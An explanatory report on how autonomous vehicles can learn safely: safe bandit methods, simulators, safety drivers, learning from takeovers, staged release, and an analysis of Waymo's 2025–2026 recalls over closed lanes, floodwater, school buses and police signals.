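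Chen and colleagues have clinical trials in mind, where a little more nausea than intended may be worth accepting for a few patients if it leads to a better dose. Crashes are different, and the formula in their proof shows how different. Suppose a road saves more time than any safe road, but its crash rate ν is above the limit α. The main term in the expected number of trips on that road is

ln T / D, where D = ν ln(ν/α) + (1 − ν) ln((1 − ν)/(1 − α)).

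D measures how easily the data can distinguish the road's true crash rate from the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 crash in 10,000 trips, the true rate is 2 in 10,000, and T is one million. D is then about 0.0000386, so the software sends cars down the road about 358,000 times before it has enough data, and about 72 of those trips end in a crash. If the limit and the true rate are both ten times lower, the software needs ten times as many trips, and there are still about 72 crashes. If the limit stays at 1 in 10,000 but the true rate is ten times the limit, the software has enough data after about 9,800 trips and 10 crashes.

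A better optimistic rule would not change this much. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that makes few poor choices in every problem of this type, and its main term is the same for a road like this one. Slightly unsafe alternatives are the hardest to detect. With data from an arthritis drug trial, the researchers set the limit at a 20 per cent infection rate, and one dose had a rate of 20.9 per cent. They expected the learner to need 100,000 rounds before it chose that dose less than about a third of the time.

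#### Limiting what actually happens

Because a limit on average cost can hide bad individual outcomes, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the actual cost of each choice. They point out that some actions make the outcome less predictable as well as more costly, and give higher speed in autonomous driving as an example. Their condition is

s × (c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where s is the strength of the action from 0 to 1, c the expected cost at full strength, κ the size of the random variation, τ the limit, and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it.

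Let s be the share of full speed, with c = 0.8, κ = 0.3 and τ = 1. A limit on expected cost would allow full speed, because the average cost there is below the limit. If the variation follows a bell curve, however, the actual cost at full speed exceeds the limit about a quarter of the time. With δ = 0.01, the condition becomes s × 1.71 ≤ 1, so the car may use at most 58 per cent of full speed. Dragazis and Pacchiano report that this kind of limit substantially reduced violations in their experiments.

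The paper describes its method as needing no known safe action, but the method assumes that an action of strength zero does no harm. That is true of a parked car but not of one that stops in a motorway lane.

| Method | Known to be safe at the start | Guarantee about harm | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | A small set of actions | No violations, with high probability | √T or T^(2/3) |
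| Gangrade and Saligrama, hard | One action with a margin | No violations, with high probability | √T |
| Gangrade and Saligrama, soft | Nothing | Total excess over the limit grows as √T | √T |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Unsafe choices grow as log T | log T |
| Dragazis and Pacchiano | Doing nothing | Each cost stays within the limit with a chosen probability | √T |

Only methods that start from something safe are acceptable when a hazard can kill. All of those methods in the table rely on actions that vary continuously, so a car that must choose from a short list of actions needs another way to learn about an action before taking it.

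### Widening a safe set from its neighbours

One way to judge an untried route or manoeuvre is from the results of similar ones. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) starts with a few actions known to be safe and assumes that safety changes gradually from each action to its neighbours. Both assumptions are necessary, because the first trial may fail if no action is known to be safe, and a good result is no evidence about neighbouring actions if safety can change abruptly.

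Let l(z) be the lowest safety margin that the data allow for a tried action z, and let L be the most the margin can change per unit of distance. An untried action x is safe if

l(z) − L × distance(x, z) ≥ 0

for at least one tried action z. For example, a car is learning how fast it can take a wet bend, and the margin is the grip it has left. At 10 m/s it measures at least 2 m/s² of spare grip, and engineers know that each extra 1 m/s uses up no more than 0.5 m/s². Every speed up to 14 m/s is therefore safe. The car tries 14 m/s, finds at least 1 m/s² to spare, and can go up to 16 m/s. There it finds 0.4 m/s², which extends the set only to 16.8 m/s. The steps get shorter as the car approaches the speed at which it would slide, so it never has to slide to find out where that is.

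The method, called GoOSE, works as an addition to a learner that knows nothing about safety:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. If the data already show that the action is safe, the car takes it.
3. Otherwise, the software picks an action from the safe set that will help to settle the question, and the car tries that instead.
4. This continues until the proposed action joins the safe set, or until even the most favourable reading of the data cannot show that it is safe. In that case the software strikes it off the list and the learner proposes another.

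The third step saves many trials. *SafeOpt*, an earlier method, expands the safe set in every direction, which *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls "undirected". Finding out whether a car can take the bend at 15 m/s does not require exploring the limits of all the other bends in town.

Turchetta and colleagues also require a safe way to reach each action and a safe way back. The earlier safety function has a similar requirement, that another safe action remain. The software therefore excludes a one-way street that is dry but leads only into a flooded underpass. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, with high probability every action the car takes is safe.

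The researchers tested GoOSE on a simulated Mars rover that had to find a path without climbing slopes steeper than 25 degrees. On maps of 16 real locations, it needed 30 per cent as many measurements as an earlier method with a similar guarantee. The experiments did not use the exact rule from the proof. The researchers considered the constant L hard to estimate in practice, so they used the statistical ranges directly, and they made those ranges narrower than the proof requires.

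Many road hazards change abruptly, whereas grip on a bend and the slope of a hillside change gradually. A lane can close from one cone to the next, and a ramp that was dry at noon can be under water an hour later. The method also depends on measuring a margin, such as spare grip, that gives a warning before anything goes wrong, because with only crash data, every trip before the first crash looks equally good.

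### How many trips it takes to be sure

When there is no margin to measure and no useful neighbour, the car is left with counting. If a hazard occurs on a fraction p of trips, the chance of n trips without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 1 trip in 10,000, n is 29,956 trips without an incident. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a quick approximation, in this case 30,000.

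| Claim about the hazard | Confidence | Incidents seen | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 95% | None | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 95% | None | 30,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 99% | None | 46,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 95% | One | 47,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | None | 3,000,000 |

One car making two trips a day would take 41 years to reach 30,000 trips. A thousand cars each making one trip a day would take a month. Testing for the risk of death this way is impractical, because showing that a road's risk is below the 12 in 100 million assumed earlier for the exit ramp would take 25 million trips without a death.

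A road that is safer than claimed can also fail the test. If the true rate is 1 incident in 100,000 trips, a tenth of the claimed rate, the chance of at least one incident in 30,000 trips is still about 26 per cent. If the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, collecting the data causes three incidents on average.

The calculation also assumes that trips are independent and that conditions stay the same. If the road is wet on one trip in 100, only 300 of the 30,000 trips are wet. That is enough to show only that the hazard occurs on fewer than about 1 per cent of wet trips. Engineers should therefore count trips separately for each condition that matters, which greatly increases the total number of trips needed.

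Learning about the hazard by watching other drivers adds no new risk, because their trips would happen anyway. If 15,000 vehicles a day use the ramp, two days of traffic supply 30,000 trips. Somebody has to record the incidents, though, and human drivers may be better or worse than the car at handling the hazard.

### When drivers learn from one another

Shared reports create a different problem, because each driver decides whether to supply the next one. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) models drivers who arrive one at a time and choose between a predictable road and one or more risky ones. Each risky road switches at random between a good state, in which delays fade, and a bad state, in which they persist or grow. Drivers who take a risky road report whether they noticed a hazard, such as black ice, poor visibility or a jam.

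"Hazard" here means slow traffic. In this model, black ice lengthens the journey but never injures anyone, so the results are about lost time, not crashes.

The platform combines the reports into a hazard belief, x, which is the probability that a road is in its bad state. If drivers notice a hazard with probability p_H in the bad state and p_L in the good one, a hazard report changes the belief to

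x′ = x p_H / (x p_H + (1 − x) p_L).

If the belief is 0.5, p_H = 0.8 and p_L = 0.3, a hazard report raises the belief to 0.73, and a report of no hazard lowers it to 0.22. The belief then drifts, because the road may have changed. If each state has a 90 per cent chance of lasting until the next step, a belief of 0.73 becomes 0.68, then gradually returns to 0.5 if there are no further reports.

Li and Duan prove that selfish drivers use the risky road too often below a threshold belief and too rarely above it. Below the threshold, the road looks fast, and each driver ignores the delay their car causes for those behind. Above it, the road looks slow, so nobody wants to check whether it has cleared, although a single check could save time for everyone who comes later. In their two-road example, the threshold is 0.45.

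The second mistake can greatly increase travel cost. In the worst case, every driver keeps taking the predictable road for ever, even though the other is clear. If a driver arrives at every step and each step counts 95 per cent as much as the one before, total travel cost is then at least 20 times the optimum. This ratio grows without limit as later drivers are given nearly the same weight as earlier ones.

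Li and Duan's remedy is to control what drivers know. The platform always recommends the road that is best for everyone over time and normally hides the latest travel times. It reveals them only if an uninformed driver would choose a risky road when the recommendation is the predictable one. They prove that this keeps total cost to at most twice the optimum. Hiding everything from all drivers does not work, because they then follow long-run averages and may crowd onto a road that is currently jammed.

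*Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, an earlier paper by Li and Duan (2024), models many drivers arriving at once and a platform that takes a majority vote of their reports. More drivers on a road make the vote more accurate but also slow the traffic. Selfish routing again leaves risky roads badly underexplored, and in the worst case the cost is more than twice the optimum. The paper's remedy hides all information from one group of drivers and gives the other group recommendations with a random element. This keeps the cost below 5/4 of the optimum, and the paper proves that no other scheme based only on information can improve on this limit.

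These remedies are reasonable when the driver who explores loses a few minutes. They would be indefensible for a physical hazard such as black ice, because the platform would be withholding what it knows about the ice to get another report on it. A company that runs its own driverless fleet has less need of them, because it both bears the delay and benefits from what it learns. It can send one empty car to check a slow road and use the result for all the others.

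### Learning routes in Shanghai

Bandit methods for choosing routes have mostly dealt with travel time. *Congested Bandits* (Awasthi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) studies routes whose payoff falls the more often a platform has recently recommended them. Suppose route A is worth 10 if the previous car didn't use it and 4 if it did, while route B is always worth 6. Sending every car along A earns 4 per trip and using only B earns 6, but alternating between them earns an average of 8. A standard bandit method misses the alternating pattern because it looks for a single best route. The paper's algorithm learns such patterns, but it has no measure of safety.

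Bai, Li and Xiong (2025), in *Multi-armed Bandit for Stochastic Shortest Path in Mixed Autonomy*, tested a bandit method on a network of 22 intersections in the Xuhui District of Shanghai. The car knows the map but not the travel times. At each intersection, it estimates the remaining time by each road, subtracts a bonus of √(2 ln N / n), and takes the road with the lowest result. Here N is the number of times the car has visited the intersection, and n is the number of trips it has made on that road.

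Suppose the car has visited an intersection 100 times. It estimates 20 minutes for one road after 95 trips, and 21 minutes for another after 5 trips. Subtracting the bonuses of 0.31 and 1.36 gives 19.69 and 19.64, so the car takes the road it knows less about. After each step, it updates its estimates only for the intersection it has just left, which keeps the computation short.

The researchers ran 100 simulations of 300 trips each, drawing travel times at random around the actual averages.

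| Method | Average regret | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the best estimate | 6.01 | 0.034 s |
| Occasional random choice | 0.98 | 0.021 s |
| Same kind of bonus, all estimates updated | 0.79 | 0.148 s |
| New method | 0.41 | 0.035 s |

The car that always followed its best estimate tended to keep choosing a poor route, which is good evidence that some exploration helps. Even occasional random choices removed most of the loss.

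In the study, a bad choice only adds travel time, a few minutes at most. Every road is open and no trip ends in a crash. The 100 simulations total 30,000 trips, the number needed to rule out a hazard of 1 in 10,000, but they include no hazards. On a real network, the bonus would draw the car towards a rarely used underpass in heavy rain as readily as towards a promising short cut.

Bai and colleagues could add safety by also estimating each road's hazard rate and applying the cautious rule before the bonus. The car would then explore for speed only among roads that existing data show to be safe. It would avoid any road with no data until evidence came from another source, such as human traffic, a simulator or a car with a safety driver.

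## Where the exploring is done: simulators, supervised cars and staged release

A car doesn't need to explore dangerously on the road to learn about a hazard that its simulator contains and reproduces correctly. For example, it can take the flooded exit ten thousand times in simulation and learn to avoid it in heavy rain before its first real trip.

### What a simulator supplies

A simulator takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a reward, just as a real trial does. Engineers can also reset it to the same state as often as they like. In the motorway example, the simulated car can brake 150 m from the queue, then start again from the same state and try the left lane instead.

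Engineers usually write the simulator's rules by hand, but software can also learn them from recorded driving. The result is a world model, which compresses the sensor data into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A car can then plan or practise on predicted sequences, which researchers call imagination. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) describes training such a model and a policy together on recorded urban driving, without letting the software act during training. The policy's driving score was 31 per cent better than the previous best when tested in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather in the CARLA simulator.

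Records of careful driving contain few crashes and few cases of a driver pulling out in front of a fast car. A world model trained on these records therefore makes its least reliable predictions about the most dangerous actions.

### Simulated drivers and missing hazards

When a car changes lane, the driver behind may slow down to make room or speed up to keep it out, as *Automated Driving Maneuvers under Interactive Environment based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s moves in 30 m ahead of a driver travelling at 25 m/s. If that driver brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks only to about 24 m. If the driver instead accelerates at 1 m/s² for three seconds, the gap shrinks to about 10 m and is still closing at 8 m/s. A car that has trained only among simulated drivers who make room will rate this lane change highly, and more training in the same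 simulator will not correct the mistake.

Engineers can replay recorded traffic instead, but then the other vehicles cannot react. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, warn that a policy trained this way may fit one recorded sequence too closely and become more dangerous. Simulated drivers can be made to react, but once they depart from the recording, they probably won't repeat the strange behaviour that made the scene worth simulating.

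Rare hazards may also be missing. A million simulated trips down a dry ramp reveal nothing about a flooded one.

Developers can vary the scenes they already have. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo produced extra training examples by changing its car's behaviour, the actions of others and the surrounding conditions. This gives many versions of a hazard, but only if somebody has thought of that hazard first. Waymo (2020) has also staged events on a closed course, such as rubbish falling from a truck ahead. It repeats some scenarios there that its cars have passed in simulation, so that any difference in the results exposes an error in the simulator.

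### Copying an expert, then exploring

*From Imitation to Exploration* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes RAMBLE, a driving system that learns in three phases. Its world model first learns from about 100,000 recorded frames of camera and laser data. The policy then learns to copy an expert's choice of the next point to steer towards. Finally, the car explores by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator, not in situations generated by the world model. The world model supplies the description of the scene that the policy acts on.

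Copying takes five to six hours, while exploring from scratch can take about a week. But when the researchers switched from copying to exploring, performance dropped suddenly and the car had to start learning again. They therefore penalised the policy for moving far from a reference copy of the imitator, and slowly updated that copy to follow the policy.

The table gives driving scores out of 100, which combine the share of the route completed with a deduction for infractions.

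| Situation | Copying only | Exploring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn without signals | 49.0 | 22.3 | 48.8 |
| Left turn with signals | 50.8 | 26.1 | 53.9 |
| Another driver runs a red light | 73.5 | 28.7 | 83.4 |
| Another driver takes priority | 71.9 | 29.7 | 77.2 |

Exploration after copying expert demonstrations helped most when another driver misbehaved, perhaps because the demonstrations cover such cases poorly. Exploration alone got the car through most of each route, but with many more infractions.

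RAMBLE also has an action mask that trims any planned path leading into an obstacle in the current laser scan. The mask covers only static obstacles, so the policy must learn to avoid moving ones. On 26 standard routes, the car completed 98.2 per cent of the distance. It hit fixed objects 0.02 times per kilometre and other vehicles 0.37 times per kilometre, or once every 2.7 km. The difference is consistent with the mask covering only static obstacles, but the researchers did not test the car without the mask, so its contribution is unknown. Roach, a learner that reads traffic data directly from the simulator, hit fixed objects only 0.01 times per kilometre.

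The overall driving score was 39.4, against 70.9 for a system that only copied experts. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the car ignoring red lights and stop signs, which they had not specifically penalised. The penalties they did set also look odd. The penalty for a collision is 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second, while the penalty for running out of time is 10. Both end the trip, so hitting a vehicle at 8 m/s brings a smaller penalty (9) than waiting too long behind it.

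In shorter tests built around difficult events, RAMBLE had the most trouble with blocked lanes. It completed 68 per cent of the route when a parked vehicle was in the way, 73 per cent at an accident and 76 per cent at a construction site. A mask can keep a car from hitting a barrier without teaching it how to get past. The researchers leave driving on real roads to future work and list effective safety constraints among the unsolved problems.

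### Learning with a safety driver

The simplest protection for a car exploring on a real road is a person who can take over. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a safety driver in what they called the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car. Their small electric vehicle had to follow its lane along 250 m of private road, using one camera. The software chose a steering angle and a speed, and added random variation to explore. The reward was forward speed, and each trial ended when the safety driver took over, so the car learned to travel as far as possible without a takeover.

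Driving straight ahead at constant speed required 11 takeovers over 250 m. After 11 training trials and 15 minutes, the best version of the software drove the whole distance without a takeover. The researchers had already tuned the learning settings in a simulator, which saved them many trials on the road.

This exploration was tolerable because the car moved slowly, and a trial also ended if it exceeded 10 km/h. At that speed, a driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² stops the car in less than 4 m. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the same driver needs 103 m, so a safety driver offers much less protection against a random lane change on a motorway.

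Kendall and colleagues also foresaw that takeovers would become rarer as the car improved, weakening the training signal. Their car averaged about 18 m per training trial, whereas Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 km per takeover for automated vehicles in the United States. At that rate, a car driving 300 km a day would produce one takeover every five months, and a fleet of a thousand would produce about six a day.

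### What a takeover can teach

A takeover shows that a person objected to what the car was doing, or at least wanted control, and it records what that person did instead. It doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, because the person intervened first. Suppose drivers interrupt 100 lane changes, 20 of which would have ended in a crash, and the takeover data don't identify those 20. If the software treats all 100 as crashes, it learns to avoid 80 lane changes that would not have crashed, but if it treats none as crashes, it learns nothing from the 20 dangerous ones.

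Some takeovers have nothing to do with the car's driving. Kendall and colleagues gave their safety driver an "undo" command that erased a trial if, for example, somebody else wanted to use the road. Zhou and colleagues used software to do this sorting for 2,843 takeovers of automated cars in Beijing and Guangzhou. The software searches back from each takeover for the first moment when another road user did something very unlikely, judging by the car's past experience. If it finds no such moment, it discards the case. Otherwise, it builds a simulated scene around that behaviour, sometimes replaying it and sometimes letting the road user react.

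In CARLA, a car trained on plain replays hit a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road in 45 per cent of cases. The new method reduced this to zero, and cut collisions with a vehicle cutting in from 42 to 6 per cent. The new policy still got stuck in 18 per cent of the crossing cases and 13 per cent of the cut-in cases. When the researchers started the scene at the moment of takeover, the car hardly improved, because the mistake had usually happened earlier.

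The method excludes takeovers caused by the sensors missing an obstacle, since the policy did not cause them. That makes sense for training the policy, but the company must still send those cases to whoever maintains the sensors.

#### Correcting the human's timing

Drivers also take over too late, so a car that copies them learns to react late. If a car travelling at 15 m/s starts braking 20 m from a stopped van, it must decelerate at 5.6 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If it had started braking one second earlier, 3.2 m/s² would have been enough.

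*TakeAD* (2025) first trains a car to copy an expert's takeovers and then to prefer the expert's actions to its own. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, consider such comparisons less reliable for plans several seconds long, because the car never carries out the whole of its own plan. They used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. Their software works in four steps:

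1. It moves the human's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and adds variations of the paths that the car itself had planned.
2. A separate network, trained on normal driving and takeovers, scores all these candidates.
3. In the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate replaces the recorded path as the example to copy, but only if its score is clearly higher.
4. The driving model trains on the revised examples.

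The researchers then tested the car in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The table shows the percentage of scenes it completed successfully.

| Type of scene | Original car | Copying takeovers | Revised examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9 | 84.9 | 92.7 |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| Passing an obstacle, with oncoming traffic | 40.8 | 38.8 | 51.0 |
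| All scenes, including two other types | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

Copying the drivers helped overall but made the car slightly worse when another vehicle cut in. The small drop in the third row is a difference of one scene. Revising the examples helped in every row, though the car still failed 108 of the 587 scenes.

A moved correction is only a guess about what would have worked, and some of the moved paths ran off the road, so the scoring network is necessary. The test also can't show how a driver behind would have responded to the earlier braking, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

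Counting takeovers is no substitute for such a test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, warns that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase. Takeovers would also become rarer if safety drivers grew bored or too trusting. The survey recommends logs that separate human from automated control and record both the proposed and the executed action.

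### Staged release as exploration by a company

A company also explores when it puts cars on a new kind of road or removes the safety driver. It can limit any harm by starting with few trips and adding more only if the results are good. Waymo's route to public freeway service is a well-documented example.

By 2013, cars from the Google project that became Waymo could drive themselves on freeways under an employee's supervision, according to Understanding AI, which describes removing the driver as the hard part. Waymo first removed the driver on surface streets. In San Francisco, employees began riding without a driver in early 2022, as Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) announced. That December, Waymo (2022) reported that members of the public were doing so too.

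Waymo expanded to freeways in the same order. *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) said that employees would ride on Phoenix freeways without a driver, after millions of freeway miles in trucks and cars with a specialist on board. Employees in Los Angeles followed in January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo opened freeways on 12 November 2025 to some public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, starting with those who had opted in to new features.

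| Stage | What it could reveal | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist on board | Situations in which a human steps in | What the car would have done alone |
| Employees and guests, no driver | How the car handles its own mistakes, and how riders feel | Hazards too rare for the mileage |
| Selected public riders | Problems that need many trips, times and destinations to appear | Hazards of roads and seasons not yet tried |

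Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said that critical events are less frequent on freeways, which leaves fewer chances to test the system there, according to CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway (+ Important Note On Waymo’s Approach)* (2025), quoting TechCrunch. Starting on surface streets only partly makes up for this, because cars need much more distance to stop at freeway speeds. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 29 m to stop from 30 mph and about 120 m from 65 mph.

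Small stages reveal common faults within few miles but can easily miss rare ones. If a hazard occurs once in 200,000 miles, a stage of 100,000 miles has a 39 per cent chance of revealing it. A public service that covers two million miles will meet it about ten times. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites "millions of miles" on freeways with employees and guests, but gives neither an incident rate nor the standard the cars had to meet before carrying the public. Millions of miles are enough to find many faults but not to measure the risk of death. At 60 mph, the cars would have to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they match the human rate of one per million hours.

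Staged release also protects passengers better than it protects other road users. Employees can decline a ride, but other drivers can't opt out of sharing the road with the cars at any stage. These drivers encounter fewer of the cars in early stages, though each encounter may be riskier than it will be later.

Waymo suspended freeway trips in May 2026 after several cars drove into closed construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). After software updates, simulation and testing, Waymo resumed freeway trips in stages, starting with Phoenix on 29 July, as *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports. Removing every freeway from the cars' choices made trips longer than an action mask on only the closed lanes would have, but it did not depend on the cars recognising a closure.

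## Driverless cars in closed lanes and floodwater

Signs and cones mark a closed lane, so a safety check should easily reject it. Waymo's cars nevertheless drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in 2026. They have also driven into floodwater and past stopped school buses. Waymo issued a recall for each problem, which required it to describe the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. These faults are hard cases for the idea of a safe action set, because each time the car seems to have had a safe action available but did something else.

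| Hazard and date of recall | Cars | What the car could have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stay where it was | Drove on while the bus's stop arm was out |
| Floodwater, May 2026 | 3,791 | Stop before the water | Slowed and carried on |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Use another ramp or stay in the open lane | Drove into the zone |
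| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Stay in the open lane | Entered the closed lane |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | Wait for a new signal | Drove on when it could no longer see the officer |

The two figures reported for the freeway recall, 3,871 and 4,488, come from different recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls, which also cover the sixth generation. Both figures count every car that ran the software, whether or not it made the mistake.

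### How a car ends up in a closed lane

On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo told the regulator that the cars had not recognised the signs. A safety check can't reject a ramp because of a closure the software hasn't detected, so the ramp stayed in the safe action set however good the rest of the check was. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo's staff could have taken the ramps off the map before any car set out.

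On 18 May, Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction seven times. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo does not say how many entries each cause explains. The two causes need different remedies, because a car that detects every cone may still drive between them if its priorities are wrong.

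Suppose the software gives each action a penalty and chooses the action with the lowest. In an invented example, staying close behind a merging lorry has a penalty of 5, braking hard in front of a fast car has 6, and crossing the line of cones has 4, so the car crosses the cones. Raising the cone penalty to 7 corrects the choice in this scene, but in heavier traffic the other two penalties could rise to 8 and the car would cross the cones again. An action mask removes the closed lane from the options before the comparison, so the car cannot choose it, however high the other penalties are.

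Waymo writes about priorities, which sounds more like weighing hazards than masking hazardous actions, though the filing doesn't describe the mechanism. An absolute ban on closed lanes would be a problem when police wave traffic through a coned-off lane, or when the lane is the only escape from a vehicle that is about to hit the car. Both cases justify an exception, but a car using it should slow down as soon as it is out of danger. Waymo describes the defect as one where its cars may enter construction zones "and drive at speed".

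Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said the trouble began near a merge (Washington Times, 2026). He told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, and that the car sped up. One frightened passenger's memory is weak evidence about speed, but a merge is a likely place for this fault because the software has to avoid other vehicles and the cones at the same time.

A check that only predicts collisions with other traffic could make the problem worse, because an empty closed lane may look like the safest lane on the road. Set-based prediction would find no moving vehicle near it and could approve the lane change, unless the safety specification also forbids closed lanes or the sensors have already detected the workers and equipment. Suppose a work truck is parked 80 m beyond the cones and the car detects it only on entering the lane at 65 mph. With a response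 time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², the car would hit the truck at about 40 mph (18 m/s).

Waymo's June software was meant to recognise construction zones better and rank them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects a possible zone. Slowing helps even if the software recognises the zone late, because a slower car needs much less room to stop.

### Floodwater, school buses and a hidden police officer

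According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. At 40 mph, the car would need about 49 m to stop with the same braking and response time, or 62 m if the wet road limited braking to 3 m/s². The filing doesn't give how far away the car detected the water, so the car may have been too close to stop. But Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping after detection, which suggests the fault was in the rule for responding to water.

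The software should have rejected "continue" until it had evidence that the water was shallow enough, as a cautious rule would for any unknown hazard. Slowing is reasonable for a puddle, but it is not a useful middle option between going and stopping if the water is deep enough to float the car, whether the car arrives at 20 mph or 40. The car had no passenger, so stopping would not have delayed anyone on board.

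NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September 2025, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The fault came from a rule Waymo had designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. When a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it on to clear the way.

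Those features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions more often indicated that the car was in the way. Engineers who tested the bus rule and the prediction method separately could therefore have missed the fault. A firm rule against moving while the stop arm is out would have worked with either prediction method. Waymo's remedy is close to such a rule, because the software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus.

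In the recall over police signals, Waymo found that its software had not properly retained an officer's command while the officer was out of view. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car obeyed the officer's signal and stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction ahead cleared, and the car moved off without a new signal and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

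A Markov decision process has no memory beyond the present state, so the state must include the officer's last signal for as long as it applies. If the software drops the signal, a junction where the officer has ordered the car to wait looks the same as one where nobody has, and a check will approve the same actions at both. The car detected the signal correctly the first time, so better cameras would not have helped.

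### Fixes that did not hold

The freeway case shows how much harder it is to fix a fault than to describe it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has new precautions |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
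| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 29 July | Public freeway trips begin to return |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

Waymo's June filing, as amended on 2 July, gives 25 June as the start of the return to freeways, four days before the last cars received the new software. Engadget reported the return on 29 July, and Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) describes a two-month pause in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Passenger trips on freeways resumed on 29 July, but both dates can be right because the filing doesn't specify whether the cars in its "freeway operations" carried the public.

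*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that on 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop everyone behind them to make the road ahead safe. Rivers writes that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. The safe action was to stay behind the patrol cars. If the software classified them as ordinary slow vehicles, overtaking would have seemed a sensible way to save time.

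That same day, Waymo changed the limits on where its cars could drive, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into a coned-off construction zone, according to Tiền Phong's report on the November filing. Waymo tightened the limits on 10 and 11 November, after which the interim remedy covered all 4,488 cars.

By the end of September, the June software might have looked like a success. The November filing, as Rivers describes it, lists no incidents before 1 October, so the first nine weeks after the public return passed without an incident. Before the pause, Waymo had reported 13 entries in the 27 weeks since it opened freeways to the public, or about one every two weeks. If the fix had done nothing, the amount of freeway driving had stayed the same and entries were independent, the probability of nine weeks without one would have been about 1 per cent.

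But those 13 entries happened on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so it makes more sense to count days with entries. At a rate of three such days in 27 weeks, there is a 36 per cent chance of nine clear weeks by luck. The quiet period was therefore weak evidence that the software worked.

The bunching also suggests that prompt reporting would be a simple precaution. If the first car to enter a closed lane on 18 May had reported it at once, Waymo could have kept later cars off that stretch. To make such a report, the car or someone watching it must realise that it has entered a closed lane. Waymo's June changes included more help from remote staff when a car enters a construction zone, but this did not prevent the later entries.

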